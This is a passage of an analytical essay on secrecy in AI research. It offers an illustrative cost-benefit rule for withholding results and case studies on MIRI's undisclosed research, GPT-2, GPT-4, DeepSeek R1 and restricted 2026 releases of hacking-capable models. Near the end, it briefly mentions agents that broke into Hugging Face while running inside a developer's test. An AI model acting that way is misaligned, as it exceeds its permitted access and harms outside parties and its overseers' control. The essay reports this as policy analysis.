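Defenders of secrecy reasonably reply that many talented researchers don't work for governments or spy agencies and can't build on an idea they never see, so even an imperfect secret may slow the whole field. They also point to Apple, which manages to keep its products secret. The critic answers that Apple has clear boundaries, can punish leaks, and needs to keep each secret for two or three years at most. A competitor's employee who stole Apple's plans could hardly use them without risking dismissal or prosecution. None of this would stop a government that wanted an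 idea about advanced AI.

Secrecy also makes it hard to debate whether secrecy is wise. One researcher began discussing the question, then realised he couldn't explain his view without revealing what he was keeping secret. If his reasoning contained a mistake, few people could have found it.

AI may make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems do most of a laboratory's research, only a few people need to know about it. The laboratory can record everything its AI systems write and erase their memories between tasks, which it can't do to human staff. It might even hide an enormous speedup in its research. Data centres would still be visible from space, but observers couldn't easily tell whether the computers inside were serving customers or building the next model. Such a secret could last much longer than earlier ones, and the public would learn about the most important decisions only afterwards.

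### An illustrative rule

A simple rule can put these considerations together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Withholding a result pays when

p × d × v > c.

- p is the probability that the result advances a dangerous capability.
- d is the number of months before others find it or it leaks.
- v is the value of delaying the capability by one month.
- c is the cost of secrecy in lost criticism, duplicated work and lost trust.

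The value of delay, v, must be net of the benefits that delay postpones. If publication would help defenders more than attackers, or if secrecy would slow safety work more than it slows rivals, v is negative and secrecy can't be worthwhile. Lost trust may be the easiest harm to overlook. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission was unnecessarily secretive about radioactive fallout from weapons tests, which probably did much to damage its credibility.

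Here are three cases, with v and c in millions of dollars:

| Result | p | d | v | p × d × v | c | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model | 0.5 | 24 | 5 | 60 | 2 | Withhold |
| Training method that makes agents much better at hacking | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 8 | Publish |
| Speculative theory of how minds work | 0.01 | 36 | 5 | 1.8 | 3 | Publish |

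A narrow system produced the list of molecules, but the case for withholding it is the strongest of the three. Withholding it also sacrifices little, because the researchers can warn others about the danger and let them criticise the method without publishing the list.

The training method is almost certain to advance a dangerous capability, but several other laboratories are about to find it. The benefit of a month's delay is 4.5, less than the harm of 8 from denying outsiders the chance to study the method and prepare. Secrecy would have to last about 1.8 months before its benefit matched that harm. The laboratory could do better than complete secrecy or immediate publication by spending the month showing the method in confidence to people who build defences. If that reduced the harm from 8 to 3, the benefit of 4.5 would outweigh it, and withholding the method from everyone else would be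 worthwhile.

The speculative theory would probably stay secret for three years, because few people are working on anything similar. But it is unlikely to be dangerous, and it may well contain a mistake. A dozen people could waste those three years on an error that an outsider would have spotted.

It is easy to overestimate d when several groups have the same result. Each group may be fairly sure that it will keep quiet, but the secret lasts only until one of them publishes. If a single group has the result and a 5% chance of publishing it in any month, the result stays secret for 20 months on average. If ten such groups act independently, the average falls to about two and a half months.

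Someone who thinks a dangerous capability could kill everyone will set v far above 5. If c stays the same, the rule favours hiding even the speculative theory when v is 50, and seems to favour hiding everything when v is high enough. But c should rise too, at least for research that affects whether a system is safe, because higher stakes make safety mistakes more harmful and secrecy makes them harder to find.

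If Kantrowitz is right, c also grows the longer a secret lasts. Imagine a secret whose benefit, p × v, is $1 million a month. Keeping it costs $200,000 in the first month, and the monthly cost rises by $100,000 each month after that. The cost reaches $1 million in the ninth month, so the laboratory should publish then. If it waits until the end of the seventeenth, the total cost will equal the total benefit. If the critics are right and the cost stays at $200,000 a month, the laboratory should keep the secret for as long as it can. When the estimates are close, there is some reason to wait in either case, because a laboratory can't take back what it has published.

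The rule usually leads to a different conclusion about the evidence behind a forecast, which was the subject of Taylor's complaint. A test result can show that a system has reached a dangerous level without showing anyone how to build it, so p is often low. Withholding the result has a large downside, because outsiders can't prepare. But rivals can sometimes work out where to look just from learning that something is possible, and Bostrom warns that news of progress may intensify a race. In such cases a laboratory can still show the result to an arbiter, as Taylor proposed.

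### How the dispute over intelligence changes the answer

Sceptics may want more secrecy about research ideas than people who think AI is close to general intelligence do, though it seems natural to expect the opposite.

Two people deciding whether a laboratory should publish a promising new way for machines to learn from a few examples could assign different values to p. One thinks scale is enough, so developers will reach general intelligence with or without the new method, and her p is low. The other is a sceptic who thinks present methods will never get there without some essential insight. He thinks the new method could be that insight, so his p is higher. For the weights of the largest existing model, her p would be higher than his, because she regards the model as close to general intelligence and he regards it as narrow.

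Suppose they agree that either secret would last 12 months, that v is 5 and that c is 8. Their estimates of p could lead to these results:

| What the laboratory could withhold | Scale is enough | An insight is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New learning method | 0.1 × 12 × 5 = 6: publish | 0.3 × 12 × 5 = 18: withhold |
| Weights of the largest model | 0.6 × 12 × 5 = 36: withhold | 0.1 × 12 × 5 = 6: publish |

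The sceptic wants to hide the idea and release the weights, and the believer in scale wants to do the opposite, although both apply the same rule for deciding what to keep secret.

This is a serious problem for anyone who infers that secrecy protects nobody because present systems are narrow. If Deutsch is right about what machines lack, for instance, the discovery of how people create explanations might be the most consequential information in the field. It could also take effect quickly, because companies could run new systems in the big data centres they have already built for today's models. Someone who accepts Deutsch's view has good reason to think that ordinary papers about LLMs do little to bring general intelligence closer, but can't infer from this that no future idea will be worth hiding.

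This reversal is limited because a sceptic can rarely tell in advance which idea is the missing one. If only one promising idea in 200 turns out to be essential, p for a typical idea is 0.005 and the product is 0.3, far below the cost of 8. The argument therefore justifies secrecy about a particular idea once experiments have made it look much more likely to work, but not secrecy about the whole search. By that time, quite a few people may know about the idea.

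There may also be several missing insights instead of one. If a laboratory finds the first of five and the others are decades away, Bostrom's point about timing applies, and the first will probably have spread long before anyone can combine it with the rest. Hiding it for a year would then not delay the dangerous capability, so d should count only the months by which secrecy does delay that capability. Someone who agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that machine intelligence is impossible should set p at zero for AGI, though not for hacking tools or toxic molecules. Likewise, the sceptic in the table should raise his estimate for the weights if the model is good at hacking.

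The opposite argument, that secrecy is valuable if today's systems are general, also needs revising. If scale is enough to produce general AI, rivals mainly lack money and chips, and hiding ideas won't make that shortage much worse. Protecting model weights matters more, because a thief gets the result of that spending without paying for it.

Ideas still have some value on this view, because a more efficient method has the same effect as buying more computers. At the threefold yearly growth in efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues reported, a trick that makes training 10% more efficient equals about one month of the field's normal progress. Keeping it secret for a year would therefore delay rivals by only about a month. A method that tripled efficiency would equal a year of progress. Someone who thinks scale is enough could reasonably publish the 10% improvement but keep the larger one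 secret.

Bostrom adds that openness affects who gains power, depending on what limits progress. If computing power is the limit, publishing ideas favours governments and companies that are already rich. If the hardware is ready and only one last idea is missing, publishing everything else gives a small group a better chance of reaching general AI first, because it can add its own insight to the published work. A sceptic might then also worry about publishing the ideas that lead up to the last one.

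Hiding the last insight would also leave its discoverers with a great deal of power. Secrecy would protect other people only if the discoverers were more careful than their rivals, and Kantrowitz gives a reason to doubt that they would stay careful without outside criticism. The discoverers could reduce this risk by letting a few independent experts examine the work in confidence, provided those experts could object without losing access.

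## What happened when AI research was withheld

Since 2018 several AI organisations have announced that they were withholding something, from half-formed ideas to a finished model's hacking skills. Safety was not always the main reason. It is now clear roughly how long some of those secrets lasted.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

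MIRI was working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. It was looking for a new foundation for AI that would make alignment easier, and much of the work went into trying to clarify basic concepts, such as what it means to aim a system at a goal.

MIRI used two comparisons to explain why publishing might be dangerous. In interval arithmetic, a computer returns a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, which makes errors easier to control but doesn't make calculations any faster. If MIRI's insights turned out to be like interval arithmetic, it should share them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, even though an engineer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. An insight of that kind might help somebody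 build AGI many years later, and MIRI didn't think it could tell in advance which kind it would find.

MIRI's other reasons were more practical. Its researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up confused early work also takes time and may help nobody. MIRI compared its results to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's ideas into equations.

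MIRI's case fits the earlier argument that a sceptic about current methods may have more reason to hide ideas. MIRI said its worry about sharing ideas mattered less if deep learning was already close to AGI, because new concepts would have little time to influence how people built it. Its staff disagreed about when AGI would arrive, and it did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

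MIRI expected that withholding its research would make it harder to recruit people, raise money, get outside criticism and work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems. It still expected to make faster progress overall.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported limited progress. Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

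MIRI still had financial support in 2020. It received about $6.4 million that year, over two-thirds of it from one funder, Open Philanthropy, and chose not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million, but that figure covers the whole organisation, including the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, so it doesn't show how much was spent on the secret research.

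Ambitious research often fails, and nothing suggests that secrecy alone caused this failure. But an outside expert who had seen the theory might have been able to tell Soares whether it was wrong. Kantrowitz thought secret projects lose this kind of correction. Other groups also can't learn from a failure they can't read about, so one of them may spend years repeating it.

The policy's benefits are harder to assess. If the research produced little of value, there was little to protect, though a failed theory of alignment could still contain an idea that would help someone build a more capable system. Outsiders cannot judge because, as one participant in the public debate about MIRI pointed out, an organisation that publishes nothing may have dangerous results or may have failed to produce anything worth publishing.

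A researcher on a later project with Soares estimated the danger that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would help with capabilities as well as alignment, and would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. The researcher put the chance that this way of thinking was useful at about 15%, and the chance that it would then spread at 15% if the team was careful or 50% if it talked to lots of people. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 2% to 8%. Using the researcher's earlier estimate of a 45% chance of usefulness, it would have been 7% to 23%. The figures were very rough, but the researcher concluded that the team hadn't had enough evidence to justify its caution and should have shared more. Soares replied that suspecting he had ideas that could speed up AI was very different from being confident that any of them worked.

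MIRI's withheld research seems to have stayed secret. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader still asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced and what it had spent. The reader suggested that even for dangerous projects, MIRI could state the hours worked and the general type of project. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, answered that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each one, not because of secrecy. He said a large research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, was the right bet even though it had led to essentially nothing.

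Sabien considered MIRI's work on the foundations of agency a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to later discussions. MIRI had published some of that work, but the contrast with its undisclosed research doesn't show that openness made the work better, because undisclosed ideas can't shape other people's discussions, however good they are.

### The effect on staff

Jessica Taylor, whose essay on AI timelines complained about secret evidence, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She left before it announced its policy, but she described an earlier form of the same secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a closely connected organisation that ran workshops. She wrote that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might have to admit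 it. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive instead, who could put them in touch with people doing something similar. She also said people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing it would make AGI come sooner.

Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017. In *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she wrote that MIRI's information security policies were among the many things that contributed to it. She had come to believe that she could do immense harm just by thinking or speaking. She complained that she couldn't judge whether the secrecy was necessary, because the information she needed to do so was also secret.

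People who were there remembered some of this differently. One executive said the researchers themselves had wanted closed projects and then kept debating how much to keep private. He said he had told them to come to him if they had trouble, so that they could get back to work. Taylor said she clearly remembered hearing the rule at a meeting and objecting to it, and that it might have changed afterwards.

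Scott Alexander blamed Taylor's illness mainly on a different social circle, which he said encouraged psychedelic drug use and distrust of MIRI. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. Taylor answered that she had doubted MIRI and tried psychedelics before her conversations with that circle. Nobody can settle the cause of her illness from this exchange, and a single case cannot show how often secrecy harms staff.

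Her criticism of the rule doesn't depend on that dispute. A commenter pointed out that military contractors and intelligence agencies routinely forbid colleagues to discuss projects, and that their staff accept this. Taylor replied that MIRI's rule concealed only *who* was working on something secret, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AI. Letting people say "I'm on a secret project" without naming it would have protected the research almost as well, and colleagues could have talked more easily. If she remembered the rule correctly, she was right that it sacrificed a lot for very little benefit.

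### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described how it worked in a paper, but released only a small version of the model. It withheld the full version's 1.5 billion weights, the training data and the training code. The company said it was worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam.

OpenAI expected later systems to be more dangerous than GPT-2, though it did not claim that GPT-2 was close to general intelligence. It had already predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce how much it published. It called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment, so the decision was partly practice for handling models that might really need restricting.

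OpenAI released a larger version of GPT-2 in May and another in August. That same month two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. They had rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, less than nine months after announcing it.

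OpenAI reviewed the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) and in the announcement of the full release, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A survey by researchers at Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version OpenAI had released in August, so withholding the full model had kept very little persuasive power from anyone. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but did not consider it reliable enough to use alone.

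The lack of misuse may be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was never good enough to be worth misusing. The critic of MIRI's secrecy who had spent much of a career around secrets tried the full model and thought it was useless for fooling anybody. The second explanation seems more likely, because anyone who wanted a model of that size could have used the Brown graduates' version for the last two and a half months of the restriction.

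That critic also pointed out, correctly, that withholding weights while publishing methods barely slows research. But OpenAI was trying to prevent misuse by people who couldn't train a model themselves, and weights were the right thing to withhold for that purpose. If OpenAI made a mistake, it was in judging how dangerous the weights were.

### The GPT-4 report

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the methods as well. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave test scores and discussed risks at length, but left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power and hardware used, the training method and how the company had assembled the data. The report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons.

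Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety for withholding research at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because publishing the design of a very powerful AI would be unwise. This reasoning fits the scaling view. If ordinary methods lead to general intelligence, their details are worth hiding from both rivals and reckless people.

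Yet the report contained information useful to rivals. OpenAI said it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A competitor who read this still didn't know how to reproduce GPT-4, but had better reason to think that a very large training run would be worth the money.

In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were GPT-4's size and design, which OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI did not confirm them. But knowing the design was not enough to build an equivalent quickly. The first open-weight model generally considered comparable to the original GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a year later, in July 2024.

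Outsiders lost the ability to check some of OpenAI's claims. Soon after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. This suggests that the older problems were in its training data, but only people with access to that data could confirm it. OpenAI had run its own checks for such contamination, and readers had to trust them. By not disclosing which public test questions were in the data, OpenAI withheld one of the most important facts for judging whether such models reason or recall. It is hard to see how disclosing this would have helped anyone build a dangerous system.

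### DeepSeek's open reasoning model

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved with more training and more time to reason, but it kept the method secret. It also hid the model's full written reasoning from users, showing them only a summary. Its stated reasons for hiding the reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning that it hadn't trained to look acceptable.

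On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model called R1, along with weights anyone could download and a paper explaining the training. The core method was a surprisingly simple form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in the required format. An experimental version trained only this way improved its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as OpenAI's full o1.

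Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described a similar approach the same week. Secrecy probably delayed the method very little, since two groups found it independently so soon after OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement may have helped them by showing that the general approach worked. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but said that web pages in its pretraining data might have contained such outputs. If those outputs did help DeepSeek, a company can lose part of a secret by selling access to its product.

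DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that any advantage from closed methods was temporary. He thought his company's real protection was its staff's experience. DeepSeek was trying to build AGI, so its reason for publishing was not a belief that its systems were harmless or narrow. It still withheld its training data and much of its code, and researchers at Hugging Face started a project to reconstruct what was missing.

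R1 put pressure on OpenAI to become more open. Within two weeks, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In February 2025 OpenAI began showing users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it released two open-weight models. But Cisco reported that R1 had failed to refuse any of 50 harmful requests in a test, and because DeepSeek had published the model, it could not add better safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

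### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole product, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to repair those weaknesses before attackers got a comparable tool.

OpenAI chose a narrower restriction in September. It classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The public could use Astra, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber functions, and OpenAI said it planned to widen that access over time.

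Both decisions were based on the model's skill at hacking, which was dangerous enough whether or not the model had general intelligence. Both companies also gave defenders access before everyone else, which GPT-2's staged release had not done. Defenders can repair software during the delay, so a few months may be more useful here than they were in 2019. The drawback is that someone has to choose which defenders get access. A small hospital with old software needs protection as much as a bank does, but is less likely to be chosen.

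Restricting access also makes a company's claims about danger harder to check, and such claims can be good advertising. OpenAI's claims are more credible because the UK AI Security Institute independently tested Astra with the cyber filters off. The institute acted much like the trusted third party that Taylor had proposed.

Limits on which customers may use a product do not restrain the developer's own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running inside an OpenAI test, so such limits would not have stopped them.

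### How long the lead lasts

The interval before a comparable open-weight model appears gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts:

| Withheld model | Comparable open-weight model | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | The Brown graduates' version, August 2019 | 6 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

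More systematic measurements give similar figures for 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on its Capabilities Index by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, which had a restricted release in April, defenders had until between August and November before open-weight models caught up with it.

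Secrecy about methods may account for only part of the four months. Suppose OpenAI had published everything about a new model except its weights on the day of release, and a rival had still needed three months to obtain chips and train its own. Secrecy about methods would then account for only one month. In the rule from the previous section, d would be 1 instead of 4, which would change the answer from withholding to publishing for the hypothetical method that made agents better at hacking. Withholding the weights would account for all four months, because anyone could have used them immediately if they had been published.

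The lag can also understate the delay, because developers often keep a finished model for months before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and counting from then adds seven months to the interval in the table. Open-weight developers may also concentrate on well-known tests, which would make their models appear closer to the leading ones than they are on unfamiliar work.

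These figures don't include rivals' closed models. A competitor may match a model long before anyone publishes the weights of an equivalent, so the open-weight lag is likely to overstate the delay in a race between companies. It is a better guide to how long it takes before criminals can run such a model on their own computers.

### What the public was not told

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners score AI companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, testing and the effects of their products. The average score on their Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the fall may come from revised questions and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI.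 IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose far more than the average and still run a business.

A company can also be slow to tell people about an incident that affects them. OpenAI was late in telling the Australian government about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Delaying such a warning leaves the people responsible for the portal less time to look for damage and protect patients' records. It does little to keep a dangerous capability from rivals, because the warning need not include model weights, training methods or instructions for repeating the intrusion.

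Some laws now limit this kind of secrecy. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to the authorities. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks since January 2026. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for such reports.

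These laws mostly concern evidence about safety. They don't force a company to release its weights or fully explain its training methods, and California lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A company can therefore comply and still keep secret most of what a rival would want. But a report to a regulator may not reach everyone affected, particularly people in other countries.

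### What a few cases can support

We can't tell from these cases how much harm or progress secrecy prevented, because we don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 model immediately in 2019 or if MIRI had published everything. The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, since organisations announced most of these restrictions themselves. An organisation that hid both a discovery and the fact that it was hiding something would not appear here.

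A single case can still disprove a general claim. R1 shows that withholding a method does not always keep it from rivals for long, and GPT-4 shows that a developer can stay well ahead of open-weight models for more than a year. MIRI shows that an organisation can keep its ideas private for years and still fail to make the progress it hoped for. These cases do not establish how withholding research usually turns out, and averaging them would make little sense because a theory of alignment and a model that can break into computers are different kinds of secret.

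Developers could make future cases more informative by recording their predictions when they withhold something. A company might predict that rivals will match a model within six months, that defenders will repair a certain number of weaknesses in that time, and that a particular kind of attack will become more common after release. If publishing the predictions would be dangerous, the company could give them to an independent body, which could later compare them with what happened and see whether the company tends to overestimate how long its secrets last or how much harm they prevent.
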